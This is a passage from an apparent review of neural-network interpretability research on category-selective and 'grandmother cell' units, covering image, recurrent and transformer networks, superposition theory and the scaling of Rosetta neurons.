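These figures make the networks look better than they are. Noise in the scans lowers every correlation, but it lowers the one between two people more, because both sets of responses are noisy and a network's are not. The full paper corrects for this:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

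where reliability is how well repeated responses to the same pictures agree, and is 1 for a network. The corrected correlations between people are 0.98 for the face area, 0.99 for the body area and 1.01 for the place area. (Sampling error can push the result above 1.) The median network falls short by 0.33 for bodies and 0.28 for scenes, and even the best network falls short by 0.32 for faces.

The two sets of figures are consistent. If people's true agreement is close to 1, a measured correlation of 0.71 between them implies a reliability of about 0.71. Correcting for this reliability raises the networks' correlation from 0.56 to 0.56/√0.71, or about 0.66, which is still about a third below people's true agreement. For patterns of activity, the corrected gaps are much larger, at 0.78 for bodies and 0.68 for scenes. Several of the brain's other category-selective regions resemble a person's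 face area more than a network's face units do.

Dipani and Ratan Murty checked whether they had picked the wrong units. They tried stricter and looser thresholds, and a second localiser made from colour videos. They also selected, for each small piece of brain, the unit whose responses matched it best on other photographs. This last method only reduced the gap in average responses to between 0.22 and 0.26. The two localisers picked out very different units in the same network, which suggests that many units respond to something peculiar to the test pictures.

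To find out what the networks were getting wrong, they looked for photographs on which one network and one person disagreed, and formed hypotheses about the cause. They then tested these on new photographs, seven other people and ten other networks. Three differences held up:

| | Human brain region | Network units |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Responds similarly to human and animal faces | Respond much more to human faces |
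| Bodies | Depends only weakly on clothing | Depend heavily on whether limbs are visible |
| Scenes | Responds much less if there are people in the scene | Respond only somewhat less |

A suspected difference between human and animal bodies did not hold up as well.

Other comparisons have found more similarity between networks and the brain. Janini (2025) assembled pictures for testing classic effects in the brain's face and place areas, and found many of the same effects in a self-supervised network. In Topo-Omni, the average responses of the face units to ten categories correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. But comparing category averages is an easier test, because two systems that respond strongly to faces and weakly to the other nine categories will correlate highly even if they respond very differently to pictures within a category.

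The successful predictions by Prince and colleagues are also compatible with the large gaps, because fitting the weights can emphasise whichever face units happen to resemble the brain region, while a plain average cannot. In a separate analysis, Dipani and Ratan Murty also fitted weights. They found that removing the category-selective units from a layer barely affected how well the rest predicted the matching brain region, while using only the selective units made the predictions substantially worse. So both the units that prefer faces and those that don't carry information about the brain's face area.

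### The effect of learning language

Unlike people, most image networks do not learn words for what they see. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gave it a second task. Besides naming the class of each picture, it had to produce a list of 768 numbers that another program had calculated from a caption. Its accuracy at naming classes stayed at 76.1%, but the share of category-selective units in a late layer rose considerably.

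| Preferred category | Original network | After language training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |

At the same time, the units became less selective on an index with the same formula as the class selectivity index. A *t*-test compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the responses, so more units can pass despite smaller differences if their responses become more consistent.

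CLIP also had more category-selective units than the original network, and these were less selective. Lu and Wang conclude that language spreads information about categories over more units. But they did not give a control network the same amount of extra training on a task unrelated to language, so the extra training may explain some of the change. CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the original network. Lu and Wang did not compare either network with human brains, so it is unknown whether language made the units more like the brain's.

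### Units for individual people

A unit that responds most strongly to faces in general is much less specific than a grandmother cell, which responds to one particular person. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) looked for units that distinguish individuals in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise people. They used ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities, and called a unit identity-selective if its average responses to the 50 people differed significantly. This is a weak requirement, but some of these units responded especially strongly to one celebrity, and others to several.

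Of the units that preferred several people, 24.9% in one late layer and 36.5% in the next preferred people who looked alike, at least as the network represents them. These units resemble the cell that Page imagines for his great-aunt, which also responds to his grandmother.

Wang and colleagues showed the same photographs to eight patients while recording 667 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region where others had found the Jennifer Aniston neuron. Seventy-six neurons, or 11%, responded differently depending on who was pictured. The share of units selective for a single person was significantly higher in the network's later layers than in the patients' brains, which is unsurprising because the network was trained only to tell people apart.

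They also measured how much the responses to each pair of people differed, both in the network and in the neurons. The human neurons best matched the network's output layer, while recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex better matched earlier layers. This fits the usual view that the monkey region represents what a face looks like and the human one represents who it is. The main human analysis used only the ten celebrities that the neurons responded to most often, but using all 50 gave a similar result.

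After Wang and colleagues removed all the single-person units, a classifier could still identify the celebrities well from the activity of the remaining units. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed a random 10% of all units. Removing the units for several people reduced accuracy even less, and removing both kinds together reduced it about as much as removing a random 30% of all units.

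## Which selective units have been found in sequence and language networks?

Unlike an image network, which processes one picture at a time, a text network has to remember earlier words while it takes in later ones. Some researchers think this need for memory makes units highly selective. Their best evidence comes from small networks that memorised lists of words, in which some hidden units separate one word or letter perfectly from all the others. Networks trained on ordinary text have units for sentiment and for grammatical number, but nobody has shown that these units separate their categories perfectly.

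### Units for single words and letters

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained recurrent networks to hold several words in memory. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds the activations of its hidden units back into them at each step, so the activations also depend on earlier items. Martin (2021) tried to repeat the work and describes the set-up in detail in the thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. Each network had 200 hidden units. It received a list of one, three, five or seven words and then had to activate the output unit for every word in the list, in any order. Each word had three letters, such as "cot" or "gus", from an alphabet of 30 in which a few "letters" were pairs, such as "ea".

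To measure a unit's selectivity for a letter, Bowers and colleagues took its lowest activation for any word with that letter and subtracted its highest activation for any word without it. A unit that scores above 0 passes the strict localist test, but they called a unit localist only if it scored above 0.5 or below −0.5. They included the negative scores to allow for units that are much less active for one letter or word than for all the others.

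With a vocabulary of 30 words, many units were selective for a single word. The unit for "gus" scored 0.9. In networks trained on seven-word lists with the most overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had such a unit. With a vocabulary of 300 words, the networks had only 200 units, too few for each word to have its own, and they learned units for letters instead.

| Words per list (vocabulary of 300) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
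|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Average number of letter units | 0 | 6 | 28 | 28 |

The networks that learned one word at a time had no letter units, as the hypothesis predicts. But the networks trained on seven-word lists usually failed even though they had many letter units.

### The superposition catastrophe

Bowers and colleagues think the units help avoid the superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity that arises when the distributed patterns for several things are active at once and blend. Martin illustrates it with an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who described the problem in 1961. In it, a network has four units, one each for triangles, squares, the top of the picture and the bottom.

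| | Triangle unit | Square unit | Top unit | Bottom unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square at the bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both together** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square at the top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle at the bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both together** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network can represent any one shape in either place. With two shapes, all four units are on whichever shape is at the top, so the pattern doesn't show how the shapes are arranged. If the network had a unit for each combination, such as "triangle at the top", the two arrangements would switch on different pairs of units. A University of Bristol press release illustrates the same point with separate units for the words RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which can all be on at once without confusion.

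However, Rosenblatt's four units are already perfectly selective, two for shapes and two for positions. They form a localist code for those features but a distributed code for their combinations, and the combinations get lost. Letter units have the same weakness, because "cat" and "hop" together switch on the same six letter units as "cap" and "hot". Letter units can therefore be only part of the solution, and the other hidden units must carry some information about which letters belong together.

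### Testing every possible word

A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, trained networks to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. The experimenters recorded each hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words that could be formed from the alphabet. They could therefore test the "nothing else" part of the definition on every possible input, at least for words presented one at a time, which is rarely possible.

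A network trained on 300 words had 33 units with a selectivity above 0.1 or below −0.1. Twenty-nine of these were most active for one letter, and the other four were least active for one letter. All 29 pass the strict test. The most selective, a unit for "i", scored 0.99, which means it was almost fully on for every word containing an "i" and almost fully off for every other word.

When the same network learned the same words one at a time, no such units formed. Learning lists took far more training than learning single words, so Bowers and colleagues checked whether difficulty alone could produce selective units. They made the single-word task harder by cutting the hidden layer from 200 units to as few as ten. The network then needed ten million training trials, but still no unit scored above 0.5.

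Remembering several words at once does not always produce selective units either. Later networks trained on lists from a vocabulary of only 30 words had none, although the 2014 networks had learned word units with a vocabulary of that size. The later networks recalled lists of familiar words but failed badly with new words. Bowers and colleagues think these networks resolved ambiguous blends by favouring the familiar words that fitted best, and that this strategy breaks down when the vocabulary is large.

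They also removed the selective units one at a time and tested the network on single words. On average, removing one of the 29 units made the network fail on 25% of the words containing the letter it was selective for and on almost none of the others. Removing the most selective units had less effect than removing the rest. The average failure rate was about 10% for the eight units with a selectivity above 0.7, compared with 31% for the other 21. Removing an "i" unit with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect, while removing another "i" unit with a selectivity of only 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i".

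The near-perfect "i" unit thus looks rather like the indicator lamp that Thomas and French describe. It may still matter for lists. If these units serve to keep several words distinct, a test that presents one word at a time is poorly suited to detecting their effect.

### Small networks and a failed replication

None of AlexNet's hidden units passed the strict test. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, point out that this fits the superposition hypothesis, because AlexNet only has to identify one image at a time. But they concede that size might explain the difference instead, because the word networks were very small. AlexNet's largest hidden layers each have about 20 times as many units as a word network's hidden layer.

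The words were also much simpler than photographs. Martin notes that the letter "a" had exactly the same input pattern every time, whereas handwritten examples of the same digit can look very different. A unit can respond to every instance of something much more easily if all the instances are identical.

Localist units can also form in networks that don't have to hold several things in memory at once. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a network that learned to recognise faces one at a time, with several pictures of each person. Of its 500 hidden units, 16 responded selectively to one person's face. These units are closer to the original idea of a grandmother cell than any letter unit, but this network was also small.

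More seriously, Martin, who worked in Bowers's group, could not reproduce the 2014 result. Martin trained five networks for each combination of vocabulary and list length and recorded the units at every position in the list, whereas the original study had used only single words. No unit scored above 0.5. Longer lists did not increase the number of selective units, and the larger vocabulary reduced it, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for letters.

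Martin then tried long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, whose units have gates that control what each one stores, keeps and passes on. These networks correctly recalled 98% of the seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary, far more than the original networks did. Their highest selectivity was 0.097 for a word and 0.04 for a letter, and with 300 words they had no letter units even by the loosest criterion. These results show that networks can avoid the superposition catastrophe without localist units.

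This does not prove that the original result was a fluke. The replication was not exact, because networks with the original training settings failed to learn when Martin ran them in different software. Martin did keep the unusually large random weights at the start of training. With the 30-word vocabulary, even untrained networks with such weights had word units scoring as high as 0.50, slightly above the best that Martin found after training. With 300 words, the untrained networks had no letter units in the results for single words, so the letter units in the original study probably came from training rather than chance, but under conditions that may be quite narrow.

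### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a selective unit in a much larger network trained on real text. They spent about a month training an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), without labels for whether a review was favourable.

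They then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using the network's final state after reading each text. One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. On film reviews from IMDB, a single threshold on this unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at 1 made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write unfavourable ones, although some of the unfavourable reviews contained favourable sentences, such as one calling a product a "great little item".

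The sentiment unit does not pass the strict test for a grandmother cell, although Lakretz and other researchers have since called it one. The best threshold on its activation misclassifies about one in 13 IMDB reviews. Sentiment is also a scale that applies to almost any review, so the unit acts more like a measure of degree than a detector for one thing.

Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers with and without the unit on four collections of reviews.

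| Accuracy | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit slightly improved accuracy on one collection and lowered it by about half a percentage point on the other three. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford collection, each using 100 randomly chosen units (2.4% of the network), and most did better than the sentiment unit alone.

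Both findings can be right, because the sentiment unit is enough to classify most reviews, but the other units contain the same information, so the classifier does not need it. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input and left it on while the network read the review. In a recurrent network, each unit influences the others at every step, so the other units may have got their information partly from the sentiment unit. Their result therefore does not show how well the network would track sentiment if the unit were off from the first word.

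Donnelly and Roegiest found another weakness in the network's final state, which both groups used. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence in the Stanford collection, accuracy with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding one word to long IMDB reviews hardly changed accuracy, but adding ten words had a similar effect. The final state therefore reflects the sentiment of the last words more than that of the whole review. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

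### Two units for singular and plural

In English, a verb has to agree with its subject even if another noun comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia handles this agreement. The network had two hidden layers of 650 units each. The researchers ablated one unit at a time and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

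Only two of the 1,300 units, when removed, consistently reduced performance to about chance on the hardest sentences. One mattered for plural subjects and the other for singular. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | Full network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
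| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the units do it. An LSTM unit updates its memory at each word by the rule

new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information)

where each gate takes a value between 0 and 1. At "boys", the plural unit's input gate opens and the unit stores the number of the subject. At "car", the input gate is almost closed and the forget gate is close to 1, so the old memory survives. Just before the verb, a third gate lets the stored value out, and the unit's outgoing weights favour plural verbs over singular ones. The singular unit works in the same way for singular subjects.

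For this to work, the gates must open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues found a "syntax unit" that is active between the subject and its verb and connects strongly to the two number units. The later paper *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that the unit's activity consistently follows the main subject and verb across different kinds of sentence.

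The rest of the network also encodes the subject's number, but less reliably. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except the two number units, then applied it at later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always wrong, it scored well for a few words and then fell to about 0 at the second noun, because the other units had switched to the number of the most recent noun. In "the boys greet", the most recent noun is the subject, which explains why removing either number unit did so little harm there.

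Lakretz and colleagues call the two units "grandmother" cells, meaning cells that carry specific information in a non-distributed way. The evidence that the network depends on them is much stronger than for the sentiment neuron, because the units were removed inside the network and the main findings held in networks trained from other random starts. In Thomas and French's terms, they are bottleneck cells for long-distance agreement. But the researchers searched for units whose removal did damage, not units that respond to only one thing, and they did not test whether the two are also active for unrelated reasons. Plural number is also shared by a huge number of grammatical subjects, whereas a grandmother is one person.

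The number units fit the idea that selectivity helps a network remember information while it processes other words. Martin cites other examples, including units found by Andrej Karpathy and colleagues that stay active throughout a quotation in *War and Peace*. Gale and colleagues think some of Karpathy's units might be perfectly selective, though nobody had measured their selectivity. However, Martin also mentions an LSTM unit that responds at the ends of familiar words, which needs little memory, so a long gap between related words cannot be the only reason that selective units form.

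Labels for such units can also be too narrow. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a unit that researchers first identified as responding to horse racing. When they generated new contexts for it, they found that it responded to racing in general.

### Units in transformers

Most language models since about 2018 have been transformers. A transformer relates each word directly to the words before it, rather than updating one memory word by word, and each layer adds its results to a list of numbers kept for that word. In multilingual transformers, researchers have reported some units that are active mainly for one language and others that several languages share. These units are harder to test than those in Bowers's networks because no experimenter can show a model every possible sentence.

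The sentiment neuron's counterpart in transformers is a direction rather than a single unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of models, one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Intervening on that direction affected the models' behaviour on artificial tasks and on the Stanford collection that Donnelly and Roegiest used.

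Some individual units still have recognisable roles in this system. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), another version of the same work, examined how each unit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, contributes to the sentiment direction. Most contribute little, but a few contribute strongly. One seems to respond to "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative, another to negative words after a contraction of "not", and a third to phrases like "not hesitate". These units seem to update the sentiment when the wording reverses it, whereas Radford's unit stored the accumulated sentiment itself. The paper calls these examples anecdotal, and they do not rule out that the units also respond to other text.

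Single units may also be a poor place to look for factual knowledge. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares units with learned features, which are directions that a separate program finds in a model's activity, and reports that the features were easier to interpret. To check that this did not depend on the selection threshold, the researchers also ranked features and units by their activation on the same 1,000 facts and scored them one at a time, and the features still scored higher.

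## Why do some units become selective and others not?

Some units in a network respond mainly to one thing, while others in the same layer respond to many. The leading explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so only the most important or common features get their own unit, and the rest share. Bowers's group has proposed instead that selective units let a network represent several things at once without mixing them up. But networks that are only given one thing at a time can also develop selective units, so that proposal can't explain every case.

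### Why single units matter at all

Single units have no special status in a layer that only multiplies and adds. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. If one scrambled these lists with a random but reversible transformation and built the reverse into the next set of weights, the model would behave exactly as before, though each position in the list would mean something different. Nothing in training therefore pushes features to line up with positions.

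A rule such as ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose a faint picture of a bus gives a bus unit a sum of 1 and a lamp unit a sum of −1, and a clear picture gives 2 and −2. ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the layer still shows which bus was clearer. If we rotate the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, they become (0, −1.4) and (0, −2.8), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). No later layer can recover the difference. (Bau and colleagues could rotate AlexNet's fifth layer harmlessly because they rotated its outputs, after ReLU had done its work.)

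Elhage and colleagues call the unit axes of such a layer a "privileged basis". Convolutional filters and the units inside a transformer's layers have one, but the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each word does not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Fitting many features into few units

To study when features share units, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature. The input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* hidden numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

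*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* holds one constant for each feature. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its feature's importance.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the result depends on how rare the features are. If every feature is always active, the network represents the two most important ones and ignores the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition: representing more features than the network has dimensions. Without the final ReLU, superposition never occurs, however rare the features are.

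The simplest case, with two features and one hidden number, shows why rarity matters. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the hidden number is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and −0.8, which ReLU corrects to 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, the signs reverse and the outputs are again right. But if both are active at 0.8, the hidden number is 0, so both outputs are wrongly 0.

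The alternative is to reserve the hidden number for the first feature and always guess the average for the second. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, the average squared errors are

sharing: *p*²/3

reserving: *p*/3 − *p*²/4

Sharing is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. For features that are active 10% of the time, sharing produces an error of 0.003, against 0.031 for reserving. For features that are always active, sharing produces four times the error of reserving. If the second feature is less important, so that its errors count only a tenth as much, sharing is better only when *p* is below 16%. Above that, the added error on the first feature outweighs any benefit to the second. These figures are for shared weights of exactly 1 and −1, with no constant. Elhage and colleagues found that both their calculations and their trained networks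 switch abruptly from one arrangement to another as the features become rarer.

These hidden numbers have no privileged basis, so the experiment shows when features share space but not when a single unit becomes selective. To study selectivity, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units, trained 1,000 networks at each level of feature rarity, and examined the best one.

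| How often each feature is active | Units with one feature | What the other units do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | – |
| 20–50% | 3 | Two units share three features |
| 15% | 2 | Three units share five features |
| 12% | 1 | Four units share six features |
| 5–8% | 0 | Five units share eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | Each feature has a pair of units |

Selective and mixed units can therefore coexist in one layer, as they do in real networks. In the last row, the network uses a sparse code like the one in which cat and dog share a unit. Its five units form ten pairs, one for each of the ten features.

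The ReLU in this network's hidden layer doesn't help it do its task, and training tends to produce solutions that avoid using it where possible. Elhage and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, so they trained another network to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units, a task that requires the ReLU. Again, all the units were selective when features were common, and all were highly mixed when each feature was active only one time in 1,000. At intermediate frequencies, the selective units mostly represented the most important features. Many other units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Such a unit would look selective to anyone who examined only its strongest activations, as CLIP's Trump unit does.

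In a toy experiment with 1,000 features, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) found that the network represents nearly every feature either almost fully or hardly at all, and that frequent features are more likely to be represented. Changing weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, changed the amount of superposition, so the data alone do not determine how much features overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), another toy study, gives every feature the same importance and distinguishes full representation from a partial stage in which features overlap but the network still drops some.

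The theory is harder to apply to real networks because nobody has a list of their features. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, which makes it difficult to test the claim that important features get their own units. Mixed units are also weak evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, lists other possible causes. One is that the features point in directions that don't match the units, even though the features don't overlap. The rotated bus and lamp units are an example, since each responds to both buses and lamps even though there are as many units as features.

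### Two meanings of "superposition"

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean storing many features in few units, which works because those features are rarely active together. This differs from the superposition catastrophe, in which the patterns for several things blend because they are active at the same time. But when features stored in superposition are active together, as when both features in the example above have the value 0.8, the result is a small superposition catastrophe.

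The two theories make different predictions about when selective units should appear.

| Situation | Bowers: units keep active items distinct | Elhage: features compete for units |
|---|---|---|
| The network handles one item at a time | No need for selective units | Selective units for important or common features |
| It must hold more items at once | More selective units | More selective units, because features that share a unit interfere more often |
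| It has fewer units than items | Units for parts of items, such as letters | Rare or unimportant features share units |
| It gets more units | No clear prediction | More features get their own unit |

Both theories predict that longer lists will produce more selective units, but Martin's attempt to replicate the word-list experiments did not find this. The result is a problem for both, although Martin looked only for units selective for whole words or letters, and the networks may have used other features. Testing a network that handles one item at a time would better distinguish the theories.

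The theories could also both be right about different systems. Bowers and colleagues meant their argument about keeping items distinct to apply to the cortex. For selective neurons in the hippocampus, they accept another explanation, which David Marr proposed in 1971. If each memory has its own neurons, the brain can learn something new quickly without overwriting what it already knows.

### Selective units in networks that see one item at a time

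In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks with one hidden layer and no memory. Each input was a string of 500 bits belonging to one of ten classes. Every member of a class had the same block of 50 bits on, and the other 450 bits were random, with a third of them on. In the standard version, the network saw 50 examples of each class and was trained to produce a 50-bit code for the class. The code was distributed, so the output layer had no localist units for the hidden layer to copy.

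Every network reached 100% accuracy, and up to about 10% of its hidden units were localist, so localist units can form without co-activation. However, Gale and colleagues counted a unit as localist if the gap between its activations for one class and those for all other classes was at least only 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the word networks. The two example units they show have gaps of about 0.12 and 0.2.

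Gale and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, and their results suggest that localist units form when the members of a class share a feature that the network can use as a shortcut. Localist units became more common when there were fewer examples per class, or when fewer of the random bits were on, which made the shared block stand out. Localist units became rarer when some bits of the block were switched off at random for each example, and they disappeared when about 40% of the block was off. The classes still differed at that point, because 60% of the block was on, compared with a third of the bits elsewhere.

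The number of localist units also depended on the size of the hidden layer, peaking at about 1,000 hidden units and then falling. The capacity theory does not obviously predict this fall, since more room should make it easier to give each class its own unit. Gale and colleagues suggest that very large layers have so much spare capacity that they don't need localist units.

Dropout, a training method that silences a random share of units at each step, had the largest effect. Networks trained without it had 18 localist units on average, compared with 16 at 20% dropout, 21 at 50%, 35 at 70% and 74 at 90%, though individual networks at 90% ranged from none to 125. Gale and colleagues point out that silencing 20% of the units always removes part of a distributed pattern but leaves any particular localist unit intact four times out of five. A network with 74 localist units and ten classes also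 has about seven per class, so losing one may not matter.

When Gale and colleagues gave the output layer one unit per class, as in AlexNet, very few localist units formed in the hidden layer. They suspect that a network needs only a few such units and does not add more if the output layer already has them. If so, localist units should be rare in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. AlexNet has none in that layer, but it also has none in the other layers they tested.

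Martin found a similar effect of shared features in networks trained on handwritten digits. Some digits were given a four-pixel mark in a position unique to that digit, which made them trivially easy to recognise. The units' highest informedness averaged 0.52 with no marks, 0.60 with five of the ten digits marked, and 0.55 with all ten marked. Martin could not explain the fall. Only 12 of 30,231 units perfectly separated one digit from the rest, and it was always a marked digit. Selectivity fell when several digits' pictures and labels were shuffled together, so that members of a class had less in common.

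### Neurons that recur in different models

The capacity theory's last prediction in the table is that a larger network should have more selective units. Testing this requires comparing networks of many sizes. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) does so using "Rosetta neurons", units that respond alike in separately trained models. A unit that mostly represents one important feature should have a counterpart in other models trained on similar data, but a unit that mixes many rare features is less likely to have one, because another model will probably mix them differently.

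To find these units, the researchers run the same inputs through two models and correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other. Two units match if each is the other's most correlated unit. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so matched units may be only loosely similar. For language models, the inputs were about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large text dataset. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. For image models, they matched units in an image generator with units in an image-recognition model, using 50,000 generated pictures.

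The language models came from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5. They had from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and from 40,000 to 2 million units. The image models had up to 5 billion parameters. In both kinds of model, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so larger models have more of these neurons, but a smaller share of their units are Rosetta neurons. The same held for neurons common to three families.

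Two controls suggest that the trend comes from what the models learned. Untrained networks had few matches, and their number did not rise steadily with network size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' responses no longer lined up by input, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

The evidence for an exact power law is weaker. The curves fit the data with *R*² around 0.99, but each is based on only three to six model sizes, and almost any smooth curve would fit three rising points well. DINOv3, a recent image model, is an exception and shows no steady growth. Its training method keeps the middle layers similar to how they were earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among the units.

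### Why shared neurons grow more slowly than the network

Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth to features sharing a limited budget. In their explanation, the features are ranked from most to least important, and feature *r* has importance *w*ᵣ = *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature's isolation, *s*ᵣ, is calculated for the unit that represents it most cleanly. It equals the unit's variation that comes from the feature divided by the variation that comes from everything else. At *s* = 9, nine-tenths of the unit's variation comes from the feature.

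The network is assumed to choose the isolations that

maximise Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where *N* is the number of units and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolation has diminishing returns. If we try to read a feature from its best unit, the remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1/(1 + *s*). Raising *s* from 0 to 1 halves it, while raising *s* from 9 to 10 reduces it only from 10% to 9.1%. The budget is proportional to *N* because the total variation in a layer's activity grows with the number of units.

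At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise the network could do better by moving some from one feature to another. The value of a little extra isolation for feature *r* is *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), so this ratio has to be constant. If isolation runs out at rank *r*₀, the constant is *r*₀^(−β), which gives

*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features up to *r*₀, and 0 for the rest

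Adding up these isolations, with an integral in place of the sum, and setting the total equal to the budget gives

(*r*₀^β − β*r*₀)/(β − 1) + 1 = κ*N*

In a large network, *r*₀^β is by far the largest term, so *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). Suppose a feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its isolation is at least τ. The number of such features is *r*₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), which also grows as *N*^(1/β). Dravid and colleagues require τ to be greater than 1, so that the feature accounts for more than half of its unit's variation, which only one feature per unit can do.

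If β is 1.6, for example, the exponent is 1/1.6 = 0.625. Doubling the number of units multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by 2^0.625, or about 1.54, and cuts their share of the network by about 23%. A fifty-fold increase, from 40,000 to 2 million units, would multiply their number by about 11.5 and cut their share by 77%.

The formula also predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as the network grows. The next table uses β = 1.6 and τ = 2, assuming isolation ends at rank 100 in the smaller network.

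| | Smaller network | Twice as many units |
|---|---|---|
| Rank where isolation runs out | 100 | 154 |
| Features with a Rosetta neuron | 50 | 78 |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 39 | 79 |
| Isolation of feature 60 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Isolation of feature 200 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 10 already has its own unit, which becomes about twice as clean in a larger network. Feature 60 gains a Rosetta neuron. Feature 200 stays mixed with other features, as do most of the new features that the larger network represents.

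This derivation assumes that features always outnumber units, that they vary independently, that different models rank them in the same way, and that training finds the best allocation. It also doesn't predict the observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, because nobody has measured β separately. Any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β, and the observed ones require values between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues recovered the expected exponents from simulated networks, but they had built the theory's isolation values into the simulation, so it tests only whether the matching method can detect the pattern and not whether real networks follow it.

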